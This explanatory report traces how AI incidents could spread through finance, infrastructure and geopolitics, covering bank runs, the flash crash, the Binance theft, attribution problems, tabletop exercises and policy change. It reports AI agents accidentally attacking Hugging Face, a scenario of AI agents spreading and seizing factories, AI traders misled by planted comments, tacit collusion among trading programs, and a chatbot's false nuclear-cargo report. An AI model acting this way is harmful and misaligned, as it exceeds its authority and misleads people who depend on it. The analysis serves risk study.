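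A bank can also fail to pay when it has plenty of money. If a cyberattack or a faulty AI model shuts down A's payment system for a day, A pays nothing that day and C is £7 million short. C can probably borrow overnight if lenders believe that A is sound and will soon be working again. They will be much less willing to lend if they suspect that someone has corrupted A's records, because nobody would know what A owes or owns.

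### Forced sales and the crisis of 2008

Banks fund most of their assets with borrowed money. A bank with £100 of assets and £95 of debt, for example, has £5 of capital to absorb losses. If its capital must be at least 5 per cent of its assets, it has none to spare. A 1 per cent fall in the value of its assets leaves it with £99 of assets and £4 of capital, which is enough for only £80 of assets. Unless it can raise new capital, it must sell £19 of assets after losing £1. A bank that started with £10 of capital and a 10 per cent requirement would have to sell £9 after the same loss.

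When many banks sell similar assets at once, the price drops. Another 1 per cent fall would cost the first bank 80p on its remaining £80 and force it to sell about £15 more. Every other holder of those assets would also lose money, including banks unconnected to the original problem.

*The Crisis*, by the economist Olivier Blanchard, used this mechanism to explain the 2008 crisis while it was still going on. In October 2007, estimated losses on American subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) were about $250 billion. A year later, forecasts implied that world output from 2008 to 2015 would fall short of its earlier trend by a total of $4.7 trillion, about twenty times as much (Blanchard, 2009). In the branching model, a branching number of 0.95 multiplies a loss by twenty.

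High borrowing explains much of the ratio. If banks had borne the whole $250 billion, held capital of 5 per cent and been unable to raise more, they would have had to shed about $4.75 trillion of loans and other assets. This figure is close to the lost output only by coincidence, since lending and output measure different things, but it shows roughly how much credit a fairly small loss can remove. Specialist bond insurers had far thinner protection. Blanchard notes that they had $34 billion of capital behind promises to cover more than $3 trillion of assets, so losses of little more than 1 per cent would have ruined them.

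The mortgages were also hard to trace. Banks had pooled them, divided the pools into securities, and built more securities from those. Nobody could easily tell who held the bad ones, so investors grew wary of everyone who might. Banks cut lending to companies and households that had nothing to do with subprime mortgages.

The worst of the global financial crisis came more than a year after it began in August 2007. Mishkin (2011) describes a limited first phase that lasted until August 2008. American output was still rising in the second quarter of 2008, and anyone who judged the damage nine months into the crisis would have badly underestimated it. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Investors had assumed that the government would rescue any bank so large, and Lehman's creditors could not get at their money for a long time. Banks then became reluctant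 to lend even to each other.

The ratio of twenty would not necessarily hold in another disaster. The $4.7 trillion was a forecast, and falling house prices would have reduced spending even if every bank had stayed healthy. Blackburn's *The Subprime Crisis* describes another early study that put the mortgage losses at around $400 billion, which would lower the ratio to about twelve. In an AI incident too, the size of the first loss matters less than who bears it. The direct cost of the CrowdStrike outage fell mainly on large companies that could pay for it out of profits. A smaller loss that fell on a few heavily indebted lenders could do more harm.

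### Runs

A bank run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Suppose a bank has £100 of deposits, £20 in cash and £85 in loans. The loans are worth £85 if the bank waits for repayment, but only 60p in the pound if it has to sell them today. If depositors leave their money in, the bank has £105 to cover the £100 it owes. If they all withdraw at once, it can raise only £71. Once withdrawals pass £27.50, the bank loses so much on the hurried sales that it can't fully repay the remaining depositors. A depositor who expects others to withdraw more than that should therefore withdraw too, even if the bank was sound before the run.

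Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and many of its customers were technology companies whose founders and investors knew one another. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

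The panic quickly spread to other institutions. Circle, which issues USDC, a digital coin meant to be worth exactly one dollar, had kept part of its reserves at the bank. Holders withdrew about $7 billion from USDC within a week, according to The Korea Times' *Binance clients pull $4.7 billion after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026).

An AI incident could start a bank run, although AI played no known part in the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Customers who can't log in for two days can't tell whether their bank has a software fault or has run out of money. AI agents that manage companies' cash might also withdraw it faster than people would. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik et al., 2026) tested this in simulations with two kinds of AI. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions work best, coordinated closely but were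 prone to extreme dynamics like those of a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. The danger therefore depends on which kind of AI companies use, and banks can't see which kind their depositors have chosen.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises.

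Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 14:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This created a feedback loop, because the program's own sales could raise that volume. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in total, 9 per cent of the new volume would be more than it had just sold, so it would sell faster. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 in a similar earlier sale.

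High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. They avoid holding many contracts, so they soon sold them again, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This volume made the market look busy, though hardly anyone was left who wanted to buy and hold. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

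At 14:45:28 the exchange's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 per cent. The fund's program was still running early in this recovery and sold its last 40,000 contracts, more than half of the total, in about six minutes. The market could evidently absorb the sale once buyers had time to respond.

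Individual shares were disrupted a little longer because many firms' own safety systems had paused their trading. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers, much as protective relays in 2003 disconnected power lines that neighbouring regions needed. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

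In 2010, share prices recovered the same day because nothing had happened to the companies, and investors with plenty of money noticed that the shares had become cheap. In 2008, the mortgage losses were real and many investors who would normally have bought had no money to spend. An AI system that misread a headline could cause a crash like the one in 2010, but if an AI incident shut down ports or power stations, investors would have good reason to keep paying less for shares.

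Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had a disaster that stayed almost entirely within the company. In July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a discontinued function, and the eighth server still had that function. Knight had earlier moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. On 1 August, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

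Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. In 37 shares, prices moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made up over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. But Knight paid for its trades, so its loss did not become anyone else's bad debt. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

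### Do AI traders herd or collude?

Regulators worry that AI traders will herd, which means copying the market instead of acting on their own information. The Bank of England is running simulations to test whether this could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in a June 2026 report that shared models and a few suppliers could lead institutions to act alike in a downturn (covered in The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*). The evidence so far comes from artificial markets, and neither of these concerns is evidence that AI trading has caused a crash.

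*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and separated each model's response to mispricing from everything else that influenced its trades. This remainder had an average correlation of about 0.5 across models. As with the forecasting agents that ran on one model, adding traders therefore helps little, because any number of them is equivalent to only about two independent traders. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and it did not differ significantly according to whether the models came from the same company. These comparisons rest on 21 pairs drawn from just seven models, so they are less certain than their statistics suggest.

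Ross and colleagues next placed AI traders in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the true value the more AI traders there were. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time.

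This test was harsh because the comments told the traders to use the lower value, and no trader saw anything that contradicted them. A trader who believed the comments would price an asset worth 120 at between 92 and 96, so some of the error came from following bad instructions. Real markets also include people who profit by finding such mistakes. Even so, someone might be able to mislead many AI traders without hacking any of them, by planting the same false story in their news feeds.

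Using a wider variety of models might seem the obvious remedy, but Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that variety can cause instability of its own. They repeated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, replacing the people with language models. The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so its proper value is 3/0.05 = 60. The price in each period is

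price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, it is 98, so optimistic forecasts very nearly come true.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of 15 models produced bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves, and people had produced them in five of six markets. Three models forecast almost exactly 60 throughout. The researchers then combined six models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own, and about half of the 50 runs had a bubble. Models that had made stable forecasts among copies of themselves changed their behavior in mixed markets. For example, in a market dominated by trend-followers, Gemini-3-Flash stopped forecasting 60 and began to predict what the others would predict. It earned more than they did, and the price swings grew.

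Similar models can therefore all make the same mistake, and different models can follow one another's forecasts. Neither experiment included banks, borrowed money or companies that need credit, so we can't tell from them whether a bad day in the market would become a recession.

In a presentation on herding, Lee (2026) lists collusion among the possible causes of correlated trading, citing Dou and colleagues (2025). Trading programs could collude without exchanging messages if each learned by trial and error that trading less aggressively keeps profits high as long as the others do the same. Other investors would get worse prices every day, but collusion is less likely than herding to cause a sudden collapse.

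### If AI companies lose their value

An AI disaster could also reach banks through AI companies. Investors value these companies largely for profits they expect years from now. If a disaster made lawsuits or a ban on new models likely, the companies' market value could fall by far more than the cost of the damage.

In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that valuations in the AI sector had become "more stretched" and that weaknesses in private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks) had grown (AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026)). It also thought several problems were now more likely to become acute at the same time. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 governments about rising borrowing in financial markets and the risks from frontier AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models*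 (2026).

How far the damage would spread depends on who has lent to whom. Suppose shareholders put £30 million into a data centre and a fund lends the other £70 million, £60 million of which it borrowed from a bank. If a disaster cuts the data centre's value to £80 million, the shareholders lose £20 million, but the fund and the bank can still be repaid in full. If its value falls to £50 million, the shareholders lose all £30 million, the fund loses its own £10 million, and the bank loses £10 million even though it never lent to an AI company.

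The technology crash that began in 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars of share value, yet the American recession of 2001 was mild, largely because most of the loss fell on shareholders and banks stayed strong. A fall in AI shares might end the same way. It would be more dangerous if investors had borrowed to buy the shares, because they would have to sell other assets too when their lenders demanded repayment. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that regulators worry about rising borrowing by ordinary investors. Outsiders also struggle to see losses building up in private credit, because funds rarely trade their loans on public markets.

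If investors blamed a disaster on one AI developer's carelessness, its customers might move to competitors, whose shares could rise. All AI companies would lose value together if governments restricted all of them, or if the fault turned out to be one that their models share. The worst disaster would both stop production and cut the value of AI companies, because businesses would need emergency loans just as their lenders were trying to lend less.

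### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's laptop and then found other points of entry. The hackers do not seem to have stolen the secret keys that control the exchange's accounts. A security specialist explained in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that Binance's own systems approved the withdrawals.

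Other companies froze about $3 billion of the stolen money, but the hackers moved $2.4 billion to where no company could freeze it, according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*. The loss is large enough for the theft to count as a catastrophic AI incident if AI materially contributed to it, which is disputed.

In the first days, analysts said they had seen no sign that the attackers had used AI. Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz that North Korea had hackers capable of such a theft before modern AI existed. Binance's later investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, with sham job interviews, and had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right,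 the theft is better evidence of the danger of giving AI tools access to valuable systems than of how much AI can help thieves.

The damage from the theft barely spread. Binance stopped withdrawals for about 48 hours, which would normally frighten customers, but it promised to cover every loss. By 3 November, customers had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion since withdrawals resumed, or about 3 per cent of the assets on the platform. After the rival exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, they had withdrawn about $6 billion in 72 hours. Traders who had borrowed lost positions worth more than $1.3 billion in forced sales, but Binance's customers trade about $95 billion on an average day. The Korea Times reported little sign of any effect on wider financial markets.

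The clearing rule explains most of this. Binance said it had raised $6 billion from its own treasury, an insurance fund and reserves for security breaches. Because it had enough to cover what it owed, its customers had no loss to pass on and little reason to rush to withdraw. If it had raised only $2 billion, customers would have faced losses of up to $4.3 billion, and the first to withdraw would have done best.

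Carsten Menke of the bank Julius Baer called the theft "not a crypto issue, but a company issue", in Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026). That was fair, because the attack hit one rich company while its competitors and the banks kept working. If attackers had used the same AI tool to break into five exchanges on the same day, customers would have had fewer safe places to move their money, and the exchanges would all have needed cash at once.

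## What governments and the public do while the cause is unknown

The public account of the Binance theft, including AI's part in it, changed over several weeks. After an attack on hospitals or power stations, officials could not wait that long. They would have to decide whom to warn, what to switch off and whether to retaliate before anyone had established who was responsible, and some of these decisions could do more harm than the attack itself. Meanwhile, the public would be reacting to rumours.

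First explanations are often wrong. On the day of the 2003 blackout, Canadian officials blamed lightning in New York State and then a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack during a 2025 outage that one of the company's own files had caused. Rumours of an attack also spread during the flight stoppage of November 2026.

### Why AI makes attribution harder

Investigators usually identify hackers from their code, the servers they rent, the hours they work, their language and their apparent motive. Hackers can fake most of these. In February 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software planted with clues pointing to North Korea. Governments can also take months to name a culprit publicly. The United States and Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya nearly eight months after the attack.

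AI agents would leave fewer of these clues. An agent could run on the same model, write similar code and break into the same cloud accounts whether it was working for a hostile state, working for a criminal gang or acting alone. Agents don't sleep, so their working hours wouldn't reveal a time zone. Investigators who identified the model still wouldn't know who was responsible, because a state may have stolen it, a criminal may have bought access to it, or its developer may have lost control of it. The developer's records could settle the question, but only if the model ran on the developer's computers and the developer noticed the activity.

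In July 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that the attacker had used them. If OpenAI had not asked, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a criminal or a foreign government.

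Some evidence can make officials more confident that a state carried out an attack without helping them tell whether the attacker was a state or an AI agent acting alone. Suppose they start with a 60 per cent chance that a state is responsible, 30 per cent for criminals and 10 per cent for a lone AI agent. Then no ransom demand arrives. Officials expect no demand in 90 per cent of attacks by a state or a lone agent, but in only 10 per cent of attacks by criminals. They multiply each starting figure by the matching percentage and rescale the results to total 100, which gives about 82 per cent for the state, 5 per cent for criminals and 14 per cent for the agent. The case against the state now looks much stronger, but the state is still six times as likely as the agent because officials expected both to make ransom demands equally rarely.

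The appropriate response depends on whether the culprit is a state, a criminal group, or an AI agent acting alone. A government can threaten or punish a state, and it can arrest criminals and freeze their money, often with help from the country where they live. An AI agent acting alone has no government to threaten and may have copies in dozens of countries, so stopping it could require help from the state that officials first suspected.

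How sure should a government be before it retaliates? Let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, W the harm from attacking an innocent state, and F the harm from failing to respond to a guilty one. Retaliating has an expected cost of (1 − p)W and holding back has an expected cost of pF, so retaliation is better only if

p > W/(W + F).

If attacking an innocent state would be nine times as harmful as failing to respond to a guilty one, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the 82 per cent in the example falls short. Nobody can measure W or F precisely, but governments have a further reason to wait, because they can still retaliate a week later but can't undo an attack.

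Defenders can contain an incident before they know its cause. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI made contact, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Cutting network access and replacing stolen credentials would have made sense whoever the attacker was.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which people faced this choice. RAND ran them over two months from spring 2025, with different participants each time. In each session, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Sessions took two hours and required no preparation.

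In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had established that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

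All four groups spent part of the first half debating who was responsible, because each possible culprit called for a response that was incompatible with the others. If China had done it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread. Mobilising against China would have made that cooperation very difficult.

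The exercise illustrates how a wrong guess could start a cascade of its own. The scenario's attacks were global, so China would presumably have been hit too. If American forces had moved towards Taiwan, Chinese officials trying to work out who had attacked them would have had a new reason to suspect the United States. They might have mobilised in response, and the Americans could have thought this confirmed their first suspicion.

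Participants found some steps that made sense whatever the cause, which they called "no-regret" options. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

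Participants got stuck on how to carry these measures out. Nobody knew which machines were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. Participants fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was far too broad to help them decide what to shut down first. They would also have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign. Built-in shutdown switches might help, but some participants worried about security and civil rights. An attacker who gained control of such a switch could also use it to cause the stoppage the government feared.

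After the cause became clear, every group wanted to attack the AI agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. The most extreme options could disable hospitals and telephone networks that the agents had not touched. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications it needed to coordinate a response. In two of the exercises, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might also wreck equipment that the country needed to recover.

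### Exercises in Europe

Better attribution would not solve everything. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. This time the officials were told that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with a government-backed developer, for large numbers of cyberattacks.

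Officials still lost time debating what they faced, because they had no agreed threshold at which many separate cyberattacks become a national crisis. A death toll would be a poor threshold, since each attack might look like ordinary crime even when the total was overwhelming. The legal definitions in California and New York would not provide one either, because they set duties for AI developers rather than conditions for a cabinet to take emergency powers.

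The officials also could not reliably assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer had an obvious reason to play down the danger, and so did the government, which would have had to admit that it had funded the problem. National agencies did not know how exposed their infrastructure was and could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

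In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone could download it. Officials could no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company. If a real attack used such a model, the records that might identify the attacker could be on the attacker's own computer.

### What role-play can establish

Exercises like these are good at exposing real gaps in planning, such as when experienced officials can't say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre. The same lack of planning appeared in a separate simulation in Washington in April 2025, in which participants had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), one participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of the events in the simulation. But he doubted that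 anyone could write a plan to cover them all, so the detailed plan that RAND's participants wanted may not be possible.

Role-play is much weaker evidence of what governments would do. The RAND analyst Girven says the purpose of RAND's AI exercises is preparedness, not prediction. Of the 50 participants in the four American runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and only seven of those had held the most senior posts. The rest were analysts. One run had a single participant from government and nine junior analysts. The participants had no family in danger in Los Angeles, and their decisions could not lose them an election or start a real war.

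The design also influenced the results. In the scenario, an AI agent turned out to be responsible, so participants' difficulty in dealing with one is not evidence that such an attack is likely. Every group faced the same uncertainty in the first half, so the exercises can't show how much better a group would have done if it could quickly identify who or what was responsible. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players that ability. People in a crisis will also give a long list if asked what they lack, which is little help in deciding which items are worth providing.

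### How Colonial Pipeline's customers enlarged a shortage

Uncertainty about a cyberattack can stop a service that the attackers never reached. This appears to have happened in 2021 at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a control-room computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had entered the business network through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. It had locked and stolen data, but investigators later found no evidence that it had reached the systems that control the pipeline.

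Colonial did not know that on the first morning. It shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in little more than an hour, and its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told a Senate committee that it did so to keep the malicious software from spreading to the controls. Some news reports said the company also feared it could not bill customers, because the attack had affected its billing system. Blount's explanation is enough to justify the shutdown, since a pipeline under a hacker's control could leak or explode. He also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, partly because he did not know how long recovery would take without the gang's help.

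The pipeline restarted on the evening of 12 May, but the shortage then got worse in some places. Two days later, almost nine in ten petrol stations in Washington, DC, had run out, according to the price-tracking company GasBuddy. This was partly because fuel moves through the pipeline at walking pace and lorries still have to deliver it, but drivers had also rushed to buy. GasBuddy estimated that demand in five south-eastern states on 10 May was about 40 per cent higher than a week earlier. Some stations ran out even in Florida, which receives most of its fuel by ship.

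Drivers who fill up early can quickly empty filling stations, even if nobody burns extra fuel. Suppose drivers normally refill when their tanks are a quarter full, each car burns a tenth of a tank a day, and tank levels are spread evenly between a quarter full and full. If news of a shortage makes everyone with less than three-quarters of a tank fill up at once, two-thirds of drivers buy an average of half a tank each. That comes to a third of a tank for every car on the road, or more than three days' normal sales, so stations with three days' stock would run dry.

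Drivers who rush to buy fuel act for much the same reason as depositors in a bank run. A driver who expects others to empty the stations is wise to fill up before they do, even if there would have been enough fuel for normal use. The term "panic buying" is therefore slightly misleading.

AI played no known part in the Colonial Pipeline attack, and attribution was unusually easy because the attackers left a ransom note. The FBI named DarkSide within three days. A company that suspected an AI agent might keep its systems off for longer, because the agent could have left copies of itself on computers that looked clean, and no gang would be offering a decryption tool. People might also hoard several things at once, because a wider attack might make it harder to pay by card, order food and check the news, all of which they could still do in 2021.

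### Do people panic in disasters?

Most research on disasters suggests that the public rarely panics, although officials tend to expect it and participants in the American exercises worried about it too. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who studied disasters for half a century, found that people seldom flee in blind terror and usually help those around them. When planes hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, more than 99 per cent of the people below the impact floors got out alive, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Boats, many of them private, then carried hundreds of thousands of people away from Manhattan.

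Two blackouts in New York show that losing power does not by itself determine how people behave. In July 1977, people looted shops and set fires across the city, and police arrested more than 3,000 people. There was little looting during the much larger blackout of August 2003, and volunteers directed traffic. The 1977 blackout began at night, when the city was in a financial crisis and unemployment was high.

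Most of this research concerns visible dangers, such as fires and floods, where neighbours soon understand that they share a problem. After a cyberattack by an unknown culprit, people have less information, and they may suspect innocent people. The FBI recorded 28 anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States in 2000 and 481 in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks. If officials wrongly blamed an AI incident on China, people of Chinese descent could face similar hate crimes before anyone corrected the mistake.

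Hiding information to prevent panic would probably backfire, because people who hear nothing from officials look elsewhere. Officials in the European exercises judged that specific, practical information for the people most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence. A government can say, for example, "The water is safe to drink, and we do not yet know who did this" before it knows the cause.

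### False alarms between states

Military false alarms are the most dangerous form of mistaken attribution. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected one American missile launch, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He knew the satellite system was new, he thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

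How close this came to nuclear war is uncertain. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. Much of the story comes from recollections published after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the timing made the alarm more dangerous. Relations with the United States were very tense, and three weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

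Tension makes an alarm more believable. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000, that figure rises to 9 per cent. An unexplained cyberattack could raise officials' estimate of the chance of an attack in this way, especially if it also damaged the radar or telephones they would use to check the alarm.

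### The Chinese ship

The case of the Chinese ship in 2026 suggests how a chatbot could produce such a false alarm. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The incident happened that spring, during the American war with Iran. According to The Indian Express' retelling of the CNN report, *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information and asked it about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

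The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which may have mattered more than the error itself. The report circulated through the military, and its format gave readers no obvious reason to doubt it. Petrov knew that his warning came from a new and unproven machine, but the people who planned to board the ship apparently learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely at the intelligence. Military aircraft were already in the air by then, but the planners called off the operation before anyone boarded.

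The story is plausible but unconfirmed. It rests on four unnamed people, and only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The ship's name, the exact date, the real cargo and the AI tool are still unknown, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*. Dozens of outlets repeated the account, but all relied on CNN, so their reports add no evidence.

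The claim that the report "almost started a war" is weaker still, because it is one source's opinion about something that did not happen. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with only a protest. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter cites public reports and does not independently establish what happened.

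The senators also asked about reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in an American strike in Minab, Iran. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter from two House Democrats about what is apparently the same strike. They say it hit an elementary school and killed 123 children, and they ask whether a chatbot's advice was to blame. Nobody has publicly established that AI materially contributed to those deaths, but if investigators found that it did, the strike would be a catastrophic AI incident as defined here.

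There are reasons to expect more such errors. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single set of standards for checking what these systems produce, and that the technology puts pressure on analysts to work faster. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

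Chatbots might also give dangerous advice during a crisis. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) reports that in a King's College London study, chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a war game. A threat in a game is very different from a real launch, and no government is known to have given a chatbot authority over nuclear weapons. A more immediate risk is that tired officials ask a chatbot to summarise their options and receive a list that favours force.

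### When leaders hold back

Leaders have often shown restraint when they did not know what had happened. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not fire back. That November, a missile killed two people in a Polish village near Ukraine, and early news reports blamed Russia. Poland and its NATO allies waited for the evidence, and the next day they said the missile had probably come from Ukraine's air defences.

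Governments do not always show restraint while the cause of an incident is unclear. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked a US destroyer, and two days later American officials believed that boats had attacked it again, along with a second destroyer. The second attack almost certainly never took place. Sonar operators had misread their signals in bad weather, and the commander at the scene soon cabled his doubts. The United States bombed North Vietnam anyway, and Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force.

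American leaders in 1964 had also been warned that the evidence was weak, so uncertainty alone does not explain the difference. In Poland, investigators had wreckage to examine and radar tracks to compare, and no ally was pressing for immediate retaliation. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, the evidence would be computer records that the attacker might have altered, and the people best able to interpret them might work for the company whose model was involved.

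## How a disaster changes public opinion, law and treaties

After services are restored and investigators have named a culprit, governments turn to preventing a repeat. Some disasters have led to new treaties within months, while others, some far deadlier, have changed little.

The best-known explanation comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see something as a problem that governments should solve. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A new policy needs a recognised problem, a workable solution and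 favourable politics at the same time. Kingdon called the brief periods when all three are present "policy windows".

Suppose a faulty AI update shuts down hospitals in three countries for a week. Everyone would recognise the problem. But if nobody had already drafted rules on releasing updates in stages, legislators might spend the next few months on an inquiry while the public lost interest. Even if draft rules existed, a government that depended on investment from AI companies might not adopt them.

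Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that disasters do not automatically open a policy window. Much depends on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to campaign. Later researchers added that a proposal must first reach the agenda and then become law, and that vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter more at the second stage. A president could therefore veto an AI bill even if it had wide support after a disaster.

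Kingdon's account is easy to apply after the fact, which is also a weakness, because once a treaty exists, anyone can say that the politics must have been favourable. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied the account between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge complaints that researchers define its terms inconsistently. Asking the same questions about several cases is a partial safeguard.

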